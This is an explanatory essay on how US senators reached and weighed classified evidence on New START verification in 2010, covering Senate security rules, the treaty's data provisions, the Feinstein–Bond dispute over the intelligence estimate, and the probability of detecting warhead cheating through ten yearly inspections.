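# Senate Access to Classified Evidence on New START, and Its Lessons for Confidential AI Declarations

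## The treaty, the Senate and how senators read classified papers

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that capped both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and, after one extension, expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two countries with no legally binding limit on deploying such weapons, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

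The US Senate had to agree before Obama could ratify the treaty, and senators wanted to know whether the United States would notice if Russia cheated. Much of the evidence was classified. Senators could read it only in certain rooms and under certain rules, and could say very little about it afterwards.

### What the treaty limited

The Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for Congress, sets out three central limits for each side in *The New START Treaty* (2018):

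- 1,550 deployed warheads.
- 700 deployed delivery vehicles, meaning land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons.
- 800 missile launchers and nuclear-equipped heavy bombers, deployed or not.

Satellites can photograph missile silos, submarines and bombers, but warheads are hidden inside the front section of a missile. The 1991 START treaty, which New START replaced, therefore assigned an agreed number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of launchers. New START instead required each side to declare how many warheads it had actually deployed on its missiles and to update the declaration every six months. Up to ten times a year, the other side's inspectors could visit a base, pick one missile and count its warheads. The treaty still used an assigned number for bombers, counting each as one warhead,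 although some American bombers could carry up to 20 cruise missiles.

START had expired on 5 December 2009, before negotiators had finished its successor, and neither side had the right to inspect the other's forces for the next fourteen months. The United States also lost its monitoring post at the Votkinsk missile plant, where it had watched Russian production for more than 20 years. Obama and Medvedev issued a joint statement promising to continue in the spirit of the old treaty, but the statement did not give inspectors access to missile bases. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 still limited deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, but it had no verification provisions of its own.

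General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told senators that without a new treaty his planners would have to guess at the size and capability of the Russian force. In its report *The New START Treaty* (2010), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee concluded that the choice was between New START's inspections and none at all. That was a fair description of 2010, but the sceptics were asking how good the new inspections were, and inspections that are better than nothing can still miss a good deal.

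### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting and analysing information on what the other party does. In the United States, the intelligence agencies do this using national technical means (a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors) and whatever a treaty adds, such as data exchanges and on-site inspections. Verification means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether the other party complies. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the Congressional Research Service describes verification as essentially political. The treaty's wording may be unclear and the evidence will be incomplete, so somebody has to decide whether an ambiguous activity matters.

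An example from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee shows the difference between monitoring, which here means counting warheads, and verification, which means judging what the count means. In the example, Russia declares that a certain missile carries some number of warheads, and inspectors find more. If Russia has never declared the higher number for any missile of that type, deceit is a reasonable conclusion. But if other missiles of the same type properly carry the higher number, a single wrong entry proves little. Several such finds would suggest systematic cheating, though even then it might be hard to prove.

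The Senate judged New START by "effective verification", a standard dating from the Reagan administration. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, had explained it to the Foreign Relations Committee in connection with an earlier treaty on shorter-range missiles. Under this standard, if the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States would detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The standard therefore depends both on what sensors and inspectors can detect and on a military judgement about how large a violation would have to be to matter.

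A treaty can pass this test even if monitoring is weak, so two senators could agree on every fact in the same secret paper and still vote differently. The Senate approved the original START by 93 votes to 6 in 1992, after Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, testified that the agencies would have trouble counting Russian warheads and the mobile missiles kept off their launchers. In 2010 the committee conceded that both difficulties remained, but still judged New START effectively verifiable, provided the government gave high priority to using its own satellites and the treaty's inspections.

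### The committees and the vote

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, which is 67 votes if all 100 attend. The House of Representatives has no part in approving treaties. In spring 2010, Walker's *Senate Consideration of New START* counted 57 Democrats as likely supporters, which left the administration ten votes short and in need of Republican support.

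Senators vote on a resolution of ratification, which can attach terms to their consent. Conditions place requirements on the president, understandings record how the United States reads the treaty, and declarations express the Senate's views or intentions. Classified evidence could therefore inform these terms as well as the vote itself. A senator uneasy about what the agencies could see might vote no, or vote yes and ask for a condition requiring regular reports.

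The National Security Working Group, a bipartisan group of senators that follows arms control negotiations, received closed briefings on the talks along with the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees. The briefings took place on 18 June, 5 August, 8 October, 4 November and 3 December 2009, the last of them two days before START expired. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator, was among the officials who gave the briefings. Many of the group's members also sat on the committees that later took up the treaty, so some senators had followed the talks for most of a year before the rest of the chamber received a text.

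Three committees then examined it. Under its rules, Foreign Relations is the only Senate committee that may review a treaty and report on it to the full chamber. It held 12 hearings between 29 April and 15 July 2010, two of them closed. In the closed hearing on 8 June, Gottemoeller and the Defense Department's representative at the talks discussed the negotiations. In the one on 14 July, intelligence officials and Gottemoeller discussed monitoring and verification.

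The Armed Services Committee examined the treaty's military consequences in five hearings, one of them partly closed, and three closed briefings. The first briefing, also on 14 July, dealt with the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' joint formal assessment of their ability to monitor the treaty. The second covered the forces the United States might field under the new limits, and the third covered Russia's. Carl Levin, the Democratic chairman, urged the Senate to consent to the treaty. John McCain, the senior Republican, listed flaws he wanted the Senate to deal with first, and warned that fewer inspections and less missile-test data would make future Russian forces harder to assess.

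The Select Committee on Intelligence also reviewed verification and held its own hearings. Its chairman, Dianne Feinstein, and its vice chairman, Christopher Bond, each sent the Foreign Relations Committee a classified letter. The Foreign Relations report prints the Levin and McCain letters in full, in a section of about 14 pages on the Armed Services Committee. Its section on the Intelligence Committee takes up part of one page and says that the Feinstein and Bond letters exist and that any senator may read them in the Office of Senate Security. The public could not learn what Feinstein and Bond thought of the treaty, or even whether they agreed.

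On 16 September the Foreign Relations Committee voted 14–4 to send the treaty to the full Senate, with a resolution containing 10 conditions, 3 understandings and 13 declarations. Three Republicans, Richard Lugar, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson, joined the Democrats. Jim DeMint, who also opposed the treaty, missed the vote. The Senate debated the treaty in mid-December and consented to ratification on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes, so it had six to spare. Its two predecessors had passed by wider margins, START II by 87–4 in 1996 and the Moscow Treaty by 95–0 in 2003.

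### How a senator reads a secret

No member of Congress has ever had to hold a security clearance, according to *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (Kaiser, 2010). The House of Representatives asked its members to take an oath of secrecy, but the Senate did not. Senators have access to classified information "by virtue of their office", according to the Intelligence Committee's *Rules of Procedure* (2011), printed in the Congressional Record.

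From time to time, people have proposed requiring security clearances for members of Congress. According to Kaiser, supporters expect fewer leaks and think the executive might share more with legislators it had vetted. Opponents answer that an executive agency could decide which legislators may oversee it, and that Congress would split into members with clearances and members without. The second concern seems more serious for a treaty vote, because every senator's vote counts the same.

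Senators have access to classified information by virtue of their office, but that access has limits. In the *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (2009), members agreed to limit themselves to classified information they needed to know for their committee work. Senators' access also does not extend to the staff who help them understand the material, who need a clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Each senator may currently have two cleared personal aides, and members of a few committees, including Foreign Relations and Armed Services, may have a third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

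The classified papers go to the Office of Senate Security, which the Senate set up in 1987. The founding resolution, reprinted in the *United States Senate Manual, 106th Congress*, put the office under the policy direction of both party leaders. It made the office responsible for staff clearances, a central store of classified papers in the Capitol and rooms for closed hearings. The office also writes the Senate Security Manual, whose rules apply to every Senate employee but not to senators.

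Much of the reading happens in room SVC-217 of the Capitol Visitor Center. According to a delivery notice from the Office of Senate Security (2012), couriers had to bring all classified material for the Senate there, with exceptions for four committees. Armed Services and Intelligence could receive even the most sensitive kinds at their own offices, but Foreign Relations had to send intelligence under special compartment controls and restricted data about nuclear weapons to SVC-217 for storage. It could accept no CIA documents. The notice dates from fourteen months after the vote, but the committee's 2009 rules already named SVC-217 as a reading place. So the one committee with formal power over treaties probably had to leave its own offices to consult some of the most important evidence on New START.

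Closed hearings are a second route to classified evidence. To close a hearing, the committee must vote on the record, in open session, that the subject falls under one of a few listed grounds, such as national defence or the confidential conduct of foreign relations. Committee members may bring personal staff who hold a top secret clearance, and the Senate's two party leaders may each send one cleared aide. Aides to other senators may not attend. Foreign Relations had 19 members in 2010, so most of the remaining 81 senators had no aide in the room on 8 June or 14 July.

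Senators from other committees could ask to read the transcript afterwards. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's rules let them do so with the chairman's permission, in the committee's offices or in SVC-217, but the list of permitted readers leaves out their staff. They would have to work through technical testimony about missile counts without help, or rely on committee staff, who also had duties to the committee's members. The rules did not bar these senators from the evidence, but they made reading it slow in an election year.

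The third route is written questions, which members send to witnesses after a hearing as "questions for the record". The executive branch answered hundreds of them on New START. The committee promised to publish the unclassified exchanges, while classified answers remained under the same controls as other classified papers.

Taking the information away is harder than getting to see it. Under the Foreign Relations rules, classified transcripts may not leave the two reading places except for declassification. The clerk records every use, and readers must take "extreme care" not to make notes or copy quotations. The Intelligence Committee's security director may require people to hand in their notes at the end of a closed meeting. The printed version of that rule dates from February 2011, two months after the New START vote.

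The rules on speaking are stricter still. Members and staff of the Foreign Relations Committee may not discuss a closed session with anyone the committee would not have admitted. The chairman or the senior minority member can authorise exceptions, as can the staff directors for staff. A staff member who leaks faces immediate dismissal and possibly prosecution. For senators the sanction is political, and under Rule XXIX, in the *United States Senate Manual, 110th Congress*, a senator who discloses the chamber's confidential business can be expelled. The same rule still treats every treaty as secret until the Senate lifts the injunction of secrecy, a relic of the time when senators debated treaties behind closed doors. They have debated treaties in the open since 1929, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*, although a senator needs only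 a seconder to move to close the doors.

The treaty and the 2010 debate over it were public, but because the evidence on monitoring was classified, the best-informed speakers could give their conclusions and often not their reasons. A senator who thought a colleague had misread the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) could hardly quote the passage that showed the mistake.

### What the executive sent, and when

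Tiered disclosure means giving different readers different levels of detail from the same information, under fixed rules. For New START, the public could read the treaty and the open testimony, while senators and some cleared staff could also read the classified assessments.

John Kerry, the chairman of Foreign Relations, listed the main deliveries and their dates in a letter to committee members, which the trade publication Inside Defense reported in August 2010. By his dates, the classified assessments came late in the hearing schedule. The committee had already held 10 of its 12 hearings when the NIE arrived, and members received the verifiability report two days before the closed hearing on that subject. They then had about two months with all three assessments before the committee voted.

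| Date (2010) | Document | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Treaty, protocol and annexes | The full agreement, with an article-by-article analysis |
| 13 May | Nuclear modernisation plan | A classified ten-year plan, required by law, for US warheads, weapons plants and delivery systems |
| 30 June | National Intelligence Estimate | The intelligence agencies' joint assessment of their ability to monitor the treaty |
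| 2 July | Compliance report | The State Department's account of whether states, including Russia under START, had kept their arms control commitments |
| 12 July | Verifiability report | The State Department's analysis of how well the United States could verify compliance with New START |
| 3 August | Summary of missile defence talks | The executive's summary of the negotiating record on missile defence, sent after several senators had asked for access |

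## What treaty data existed before the vote

The package that Obama sent to the Senate on 13 May 2010 contained the treaty's sixteen articles, a protocol in ten parts and three annexes. It did not include figures for how many missiles Russia had, where it kept them or how many warheads they carried. Those figures belonged in the treaty database, an itemised list of missiles, bombers, launchers and their locations that the two countries would exchange and keep up to date. The database did not yet exist in 2010. The first exchange was due within 45 days after the treaty entered into force, which put the deadline at 22 March 2011, exactly three months after the Senate voted.

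Before the vote, senators had the headings for the treaty data but not the figures. According to the Department of Defense's summary, Part Two of the protocol contains the "categories of data" for everything the treaty covered. A senator could learn from it that Russia would have to report the height, width and length of its mobile missile launchers, but not what those measurements were or how many launchers Russia had. Article III publicly listed the types of missile, launcher and bomber that each country possessed, but not how many of each. Both governments agreed that these lists of types were complete on the day of signature.

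The headings were never sensitive. *A New START Model for Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), used the same format to draft model declarations for the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

### What the two sides shared early

Governments can agree to apply parts of a treaty after signing it but before it enters into force. The executive branch's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, explained which parts of New START would apply during that period.

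The main data exchanged early were site diagrams, which mark the areas of a base or factory that inspectors may enter. These were due within 45 days after signature, by 23 May 2010. The two governments also agreed to send each other some of the treaty's notifications early. However, the diagrams show a site's layout but not its contents, and the full count of missiles and warheads would not be exchanged until after the treaty entered into force.

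The public could not see the diagrams either, because the ban on publishing them was one of the provisions that applied early. It is less clear whether any senator saw them. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee described the verification material it had reviewed, it named three classified reports but no diagrams.

### What the database would hold

Each missile and heavy bomber would have a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. The owner would print it on the bomber or missile, and on the missile's canister if it had one. The database would list the identifier and location of every missile and bomber, deployed or not. Edward Warner, the Defense Department's representative at the talks, said the identifiers were meant to help with verification, according to DVIDS's *New START Treaty to Take Effect Feb. 5*, a Pentagon news report.

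The life of one Russian missile shows how the entries would change:

1. At least 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile leaves the factory, Russia notifies the United States and gives the missile's identifier. American satellites then have a chance to watch it leave.
2. When a crew loads the missile into a launcher at a base, both become "deployed", and Russia reports the change within five days.
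3. If the crew takes the missile out for maintenance, missile and launcher both become "non-deployed". Russia has another five days to report that, and must report again when the missile goes back.
4. A move to another base, a test launch, an accident or the missile's destruction each requires a further notice.

The messages go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that the two governments keep for such messages. Each side also updates the whole database every six months. Bombers need two entries because a bomber visiting another airfield is still "based" at home but "located" where it has landed.

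In the treaty's first 11 months the two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, or about five a day, according to the Congressional Research Service. These notices kthe treaty database current, and much of its value came from the updates. An American analyst could compare each notice with satellite pictures and, over time, learn how long a given missile usually spent in maintenance. None of this could have begun before the treaty took effect in February 2011.

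The database was less detailed on warheads. It would give each country's total of deployed warheads by type of missile, but not the number on any particular missile. Only inspectors would learn that, and only for the base they were visiting.

Senators knew even less about how much telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, they would get. Under START, the two sides had exchanged nearly all of it. New START allowed exchanges covering up to five launches a year, an equal number from each side, but only if both agreed, and they would decide in the year after the tests. Senators could not have found out from any document, secret or otherwise, how much Russian telemetry the treaty would produce, because the two governments had not yet decided.

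### What each side could publish

Article VII of the treaty contains the rules on releasing data to the public. They turn on whose data it is and how precise it is:

- Each country may publish data about its own strategic arms.
- It may publish what it has learned from the other country only after both agree in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the body in which the two governments discuss how the treaty is working.
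- Either country may publish both countries' totals under the treaty's three central limits without further agreement.
- Geographic coordinates, unique identifiers, site diagrams and the diagrams of coastlines and waters stay closed unless both countries agree in the commission to release them.

The United States could therefore describe its own forces base by base, but it needed Russia's consent to publish the Russian declaration for even one base. The ban on publishing coordinates, identifiers and diagrams seems to cover a country's own data too, since the executive's analysis mentions no exception.

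The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance published the first totals from the treaty database on 1 June 2011, in *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The database had an entry for every missile and bomber on both sides. The fact sheet gave only three totals for each country, without locations or serial numbers. The six figures described the forces as of 5 February, almost four months earlier.

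These rules all concern release to the public. The executive's analysis of Article VII mentions no limit on what a government may show its own legislature. Once the database existed, a senator's access would therefore depend on American rules and the administration's willingness to grant it, and Russia would have no formal say.

### What senators used instead

The obvious substitute source on Russian forces was the data left over from START, but the newest of it was more than a year old by the time of the vote. Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, had warned in November 2009 that the United States would lose "a significant source of information" when that treaty expired.

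The old data also had a gap in its warhead counts. START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so every deployed SS-24, a Russian missile that could travel by rail, counted as ten, whatever it actually carried. The data was therefore a good guide to how many missiles Russia had recently had but a poorer one to how many warheads were on them, and New START's biggest change was to limit those warheads directly.

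Senators had to rely on intelligence estimates. They could draw on the National Intelligence Estimate and, in the Armed Services Committee, a closed briefing about Russia's forces. Estimates made without inspections called for some caution. The Foreign Relations Committee recalled that some pre-START American estimates of Soviet weapons production had proved too high once inspectors visited the bases. But it added that the end of the Cold War had also changed both Russian forces and American perceptions of them.

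The missing figures mattered to the debate over what the treaty would achieve. The committee thought it very likely that economic pressure would shrink Russian forces with or without a treaty, and it discussed what Russia might do "if" its plans called for numbers well below the limits. A current Russian declaration would have shown how much room Russia already had under each ceiling, but not whether Russia could cheat undetected, because declared figures still have to be verified.

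Senators had much firmer information about American forces. Their main source was the ten-year modernisation plan that had arrived with the treaty, known as the 1251 report after the section of the law that required it. The plan itself was classified, but the administration issued a public fact sheet with it, and the committee later printed the main force numbers in its open report:

| | Forces in 2010 | Planned under New START |
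|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 450 silos | Up to 420 missiles, each with one warhead |
| Missile submarines | 14, with 24 launch tubes each | 14, with 20 tubes each and no more than 240 missiles deployed in all |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 94 | Up to 60 |

The planned figures add up to 720, but the treaty allowed 700. When a senator asked about this in writing, Robert Gates, by then secretary of defence, replied that the plan was a baseline. The treaty gave the United States years to make its reductions, and the department wanted to keep the choice of the last cuts open. So even the American numbers, the best that senators had, were incomplete, though in this case the administration was not hiding a decision it had already made.

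Several senators asked why 700 missiles and bombers were now enough when the Defense and Energy departments had recommended 862 in 2008. Gates answered that much of the difference came from the way the treaty counted. The 2008 figure assumed that all 14 submarines had all 24 tubes filled, for a total of 336 missiles. Under New START the navy could keep 14 submarines and count only 240 missiles, because two submarines were normally in long-term maintenance with no missiles aboard and the other 12 would carry 20 each. That accounts for 96 of the difference of 162. For the rest, Gates relied on the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, which had concluded that the United States could deter an attack with fewer missiles and bombers.

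Republican opponents on the committee complained that the administration had withheld the analysis by US Strategic Command, the military command that operates the nuclear forces. Senators did have the command's conclusion. General Chilton, its head, had told them that a force of 700 would be "sufficiently robust and flexible", and seven former commanders had written to say much the same. But Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had explained that the review's result assumed parallel Russian reductions to the treaty's ceiling. Senators needed the calculations, as well as the general's assurance, to judge how much depended on that assumption. Because the analysis was American, Article VII did not require the administration to get Russian consent before sharing it, though there may have been good military reasons for keeping it within the Pentagon.

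### One missile base

After the treaty entered into force, American inspectors could visit a Russian base for mobile missiles at short notice. Within an hour of the inspectors naming the base, the Russians had to stop removing missiles, launchers or anything large enough to hide one. The Russians then told the inspectors where each missile was and how many warheads it carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and after the preliminaries the Russians had five hours to take them to it (12 for a missile in a silo). The Russians could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them.

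The dispute over the National Intelligence Estimate is partly about what analysts could infer from ten such visits a year. The table compares what different people could know about this one base.

| | Before entry into force | After the first data exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whatever Russia or outside analysts had published | National totals as well, but no treaty data on this base unless Russia published its own or agreed to a release |
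| A US senator | Classified intelligence on Russian forces, and ageing START data | Newer intelligence, and the base's database entries if the administration shared them |
| A US inspector | No right to enter after 5 December 2009 | The position and declared warheads of each missile present, and a count on one of them |

The United States had published more about its missiles than Russia had, so anyone who read the committee's report knew that each American land-based missile was to carry a single warhead. A Russian inspector at an American base could also hear the declared number of warheads on every missile there and check one missile by looking at it. The treaty gave American senators no such right in either country. They would learn what their own executive decided to tell them, or what the Senate required it to report as a condition of its consent.

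## The National Intelligence Estimate and two opposite readings of it

Without current figures from Russia, senators had to rely on the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), in which the US intelligence agencies set out what they expected to be able to find out. The agencies finished drafting it in June 2010. The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee studied the evidence and came to opposite conclusions. Christopher Bond, in *New START Treaty* (2010), a floor speech of 18 November, said he had "no doubt" that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Dianne Feinstein, in a speech of the same title (2010) four weeks later, called monitoring "adequate". Party loyalty does not fully explain the split between Bond, a Republican who opposed the treaty, and Feinstein, a Democrat who supported it. Bond said he was at first inclined to vote yes and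 that classified intelligence changed his mind.

### How the committee examined the estimate

Feinstein had pressed for strong monitoring provisions before the estimate was written. In November 2009 she and Jon Kyl travelled to Geneva, where the two governments were still negotiating. She warned both delegations that it would be hard to find 67 senators to agree that the sky is blue. She also told Anatoly Antonov, the head of the Russian delegation, that she would have to assure the Senate that the treaty gave the intelligence agencies what they needed.

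The committee began its review after Obama submitted the treaty, and the review covered the agencies' analyses of how they would monitor earlier treaties. The NIE arrived on 30 June, so members could read it before and after the Fourth of July recess. Senior intelligence officials testified about it at a committee hearing in July. The committee then sent the agencies more than 70 written questions and received detailed, classified answers. Its staff took part in more than a dozen meetings and briefings, mostly about monitoring and intelligence collection. Feinstein also spoke to three successive directors of national intelligence.

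The Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees considered the estimate in closed sessions on 14 July. The notice for the Foreign Relations session, *The New START Treaty (Treaty Doc. 111-5)* (2010), marked the session "Top Secret". Members at that session discussed the NIE alongside the State Department's reports on compliance and verifiability.

Feinstein told the Senate that none of the officials at her committee's hearing had questioned the NIE's validity or its judgements. That is weaker support for the treaty than it may sound, because an official can agree with an estimate that some Russian weapons will be hard to count.

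Feinstein and Bond each urged colleagues to read the classified letters they had written about the treaty. Any senator could also see the NIE and the answers to the 70 questions.

### What is publicly known about the contents

Neither Feinstein nor Bond quoted the NIE in their speeches, and neither gave the agencies' level of confidence about any of the treaty's limits. In 2010 the public had to piece the contents together from remarks by people who had read the document or had talked to someone who had:

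- Feinstein said that the NIE dealt with the agencies' ability to monitor the treaty's limits. It also examined in detail whether 18 inspections a year would be enough. Ten of these were visits to bases with deployed weapons, and eight were visits to other sites.
- Robert Gates wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that his department had used the NIE to assess Russian cheating and "breakout", meaning a rapid expansion of forces beyond the limits after open or secret preparation.
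- The Washington Times (2010) reported on 22 November, citing unnamed sources familiar with the NIE, that it called for more investment in satellites and other overhead surveillance to check Russian compliance.

The last of these caused a small dispute. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a private group that supported the treaty, told The Washington Times that intelligence agencies naturally want more resources. In his view, the request did not affect the "bottom line finding" that New START was effectively verifiable. But verifiability is a policy judgement, and the State Department warned readers not to confuse its assessment of verifiability with the agencies' confidence in their monitoring. A favourable verdict from the administration is therefore weak evidence of the agencies' confidence.

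Feinstein also cited the need for satellites, but in support of the treaty. She quoted an earlier article from the same newspaper, which reported that without a treaty the agencies would have to turn more satellites towards Russia, reducing coverage of Iraq and Afghanistan. Both reports could be true, since the agencies may have wanted more satellites to monitor the treaty well and expected to need still more coverage without it.

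The rest of the NIE's contents can only be inferred. The agencies were probably less confident about counting warheads than about counting missiles and bombers. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which had read the NIE, conceded that Russian warheads would still be hard to count, and the Senate Intelligence Committee had publicly reported the same weakness in 1992. The NIE also probably described particular ways Russia might cheat, because Gates's department drew on it to judge how much cheating would matter. Whether the agencies disagreed is harder to infer, because neither speech contains evidence either way. A declassified text of the NIE would settle all three points.

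### Where Feinstein and Bond disagreed

Both senators thought that Russia's forces were already below the treaty's limits or close to them, but they drew opposite conclusions. Bond concluded that only the United States would have to make cuts, and that it would get little in return. Feinstein thought Russia had little reason to cheat, because it would have to reverse ten years of decline in secret and risk being caught, when it could simply withdraw from the treaty, as the United States had withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under President George W. Bush.

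The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows nuclear forces, wrote in *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* that Russia was below the limit on launchers but would have to make significant cuts in warheads. If that is right, Bond was wrong to call the reductions one-sided. It also slightly weakens Feinstein's argument, because a country that has to give up warheads has more reason to hide some.

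The main disagreement was about how the treaty counted warheads. START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so American analysts could calculate START's warhead total from satellite pictures of launchers. Bond called this rule "critical". He said that Russia had obstructed American inspections of the warheads on certain missiles, and that the United States could still verify START's limit only because the counting rule did not depend on those inspections. Under New START, the United States would have to rely mainly on the kind of inspection that Russia had obstructed.

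Feinstein saw the same change as an improvement. Inspectors would count the actual warheads on a missile, so there would be "no more guessing" whether it carried one or eight. The United States would also need less data from Russian missile tests, which had helped analysts work out how many warheads each type could carry. The Federation of American Scientists added that START's total was precise but only indirectly related to the actual number of warheads. START had used launchers as a proxy for missiles and missiles as a proxy for warheads, and the result could be off by a third.

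START limited a number that satellites could check well but that might differ a good deal from the number of real warheads, while New START limited the real warheads, which are harder to check. Senators could agree about everything in the NIE and still prefer different rules, the old one if they most wanted a number that could be checked well and the new one if they most wanted to limit what Russia had actually deployed.

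The negotiators had tried to learn from obstruction in START inspections, where the covers the Russians put over warheads sometimes made the warheads hard to count. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, New START required a country to demonstrate a hard cover before first using it, and to let the other side's inspectors measure it. If the Russians said an object on the front of a missile was not a warhead, inspectors could also use radiation detectors to check. The committee admitted that it could not know whether disputes over covers would return.

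Feinstein also defended the overall number of inspections, which had fallen from 28 a year under START to 18. She said Russia had half as many sites to inspect as in 1991, and the new base visits combined what had been two separate inspections. This was a good answer to complaints about the total, but Bond was concerned more narrowly with the ten visits in which inspectors could count warheads.

Bond also argued that Russia could prepare to exceed the limits without breaking the treaty. It could deploy a missile with one warhead, test the same type with six, and store the other five nearby. Doing this with 100 missiles would give Russia 500 extra warheads ready to load. The treaty did not limit spare missiles either. The Federation of American Scientists replied that START had limited only some spare mobile missiles, and that rapid loading was mainly a Russian worry about the United States,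 because American submarine missiles would have many empty warhead slots while Russian missiles would be closer to full. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee pointed out that Russia would need to build more missiles to get the same spare capacity, and that its notices of missiles leaving the factory would help reveal a build-up. These replies make a large Russian breakout seem unlikely, but they do not show that the United States would know how many spare warheads were in storage, because the treaty did not require Russia to declare them.

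Both senators accepted that the United States would know more about Russian forces with the treaty than without it. Feinstein quoted James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, as saying that from an intelligence perspective "we're better off with it." Bond replied that in some important respects the gain might be modest or even insignificant, and referred colleagues to his classified letter for the reasons. He suggested that a simpler confidence-building agreement could have provided the same information without requiring the United States to cut its forces.

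Some evidence counts against that suggestion. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recounted that the Bush administration had proposed a less formal arrangement with voluntary data exchanges and visits. Russia wanted a binding treaty, and the two governments failed to agree in 2007 and 2008. Bond did not explain why Russia would accept in 2010 an arrangement it had rejected two years before.

The State Department published *A Rebuttal to Sen. Kit Bond's November 18, 2010 Floor Speech* on 24 November, six days after Bond spoke, according to its publications list, *Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, Other Releases*. The rebuttal did not end the matter in the Senate. In a speech in the Congressional Record, another senator quoted Bond's conclusion, mentioned the classified assessment behind it and agreed that the 1,550 limit "cannot be conclusively verified". Bond had said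 "reliably", and the difference is important because a check can be reliable enough for most purposes without being conclusive.

### What ten inspections can find

Bond said that ten warhead inspections a year would sample only 2 to 3% of the Russian force, which implies a force of about 330 to 500 missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists called the percentage irrelevant, because the chance of detecting cheating depends on how many missiles inspectors check and very little on how many Russia has.

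Suppose Russia has put more warheads than it declared on 10% of its missiles. An inspector who picks one missile at random has a 90% chance of picking a correctly declared one. The chance of missing the overloaded missiles is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, with two picks and 0.9^10, or about 35%, with ten. Ten picks therefore have a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. In general, if a share *p* of the missiles is overloaded and inspectors check *n* missiles, they find at least one overloaded missile with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

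This formula leaves out the size of the force, which matters a little because inspectors would not check the same missile twice in a year. If 40 of 400 missiles were overloaded, checking ten different missiles would give a 65.6% chance of finding at least one of them, compared with 65.1% from the formula. The federation was right that the size of the force hardly matters, and Bond's figure of 2 to 3% is not very informative.

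The next table gives the results for one and three years of inspections. The last two columns show the chance of finding at least two overloaded missiles, which matters for Bond's other argument.

| Share of missiles overloaded | At least one in 10 checks | At least one in 30 checks | At least two in 10 checks | At least two in 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 2% | 12% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 26% | 82% |
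| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | 62% | 99% |

In the floor debate of 19 December, recorded in the Congressional Record, one senator called for more inspections, arguing that a given amount of cheating matters more when arsenals are small. With thirty missile checks a year, the United States would have had the same odds of detecting cheating after one year that the treaty gave it after three.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

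- Inspectors choose at random, and every missile is equally likely to be chosen.
- The same share of the force stays overloaded for the whole period.
- Inspectors always count correctly, and the Russians cannot unload or remove a missile once they know that a base will be inspected.
- All ten visits go to missile bases.

The last assumption is too generous, because the ten visits also had to cover bomber bases. If two visits went to those bases, inspectors would check only eight missiles, and the chance of detection would fall from 65% to 57%. The first assumption is doubtful too, because a cheater could put the extra warheads on submarines at sea and mobile missiles on patrol, away from the bases that inspectors visit. If inspectors could reach only half of the overloaded missiles, so that one pick in twenty found one, ten checks would succeed about 40% of the time.

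Other departures from the assumptions would help the inspectors. They did not have to choose at random, and could use satellite pictures of unusual activity to decide where to look. How the cheating was spread across the force would also matter. If Russia had ten equal bases and overloaded every missile at one of them, inspectors who visited each base once would be certain to find the cheating.

The inspectors also chose their missile only after hearing the declared figure for every missile at the base, so a false figure for any of them risked detection. The treaty database gave only totals for each type, although the Federation of American Scientists wrote as if the regular data exchange listed the warheads on each missile. Russia could instead have told inspectors the truth at each base and understated the national total. The formula does not cover this case, in which every count would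 match what the inspectors had been told and analysts would have to notice that the figures from the bases did not fit the total.

The federation chose 10% as its example because it thought nobody would claim that 10% more or fewer weapons made a noticeable military difference. But overloading 10% of the missiles would not necessarily add 10% more warheads. If 40 missiles out of 400 each carried three extra warheads, Russia would have 120 more than it declared, or about 8% of the 1,550 limit. With five extra warheads each, as in Bond's example, it would have 200 more, or 13%. Overloading 2% of the missiles in the same way would add 24 to 40 warheads. Inspectors would probably miss cheating on that scale even after three years, so the treaty's supporters had to rely partly on the judgement that so few warheads would not matter.

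### What one overloaded missile would prove

Bond's second argument was that if inspectors found a missile with more warheads than Russia had declared, this would not show that Russia had exceeded 1,550 in all. The declaration would be false and suspicious, he said, but the Russians could always make some excuse. This argument does not depend on the size of the sample, and the statistics support it.

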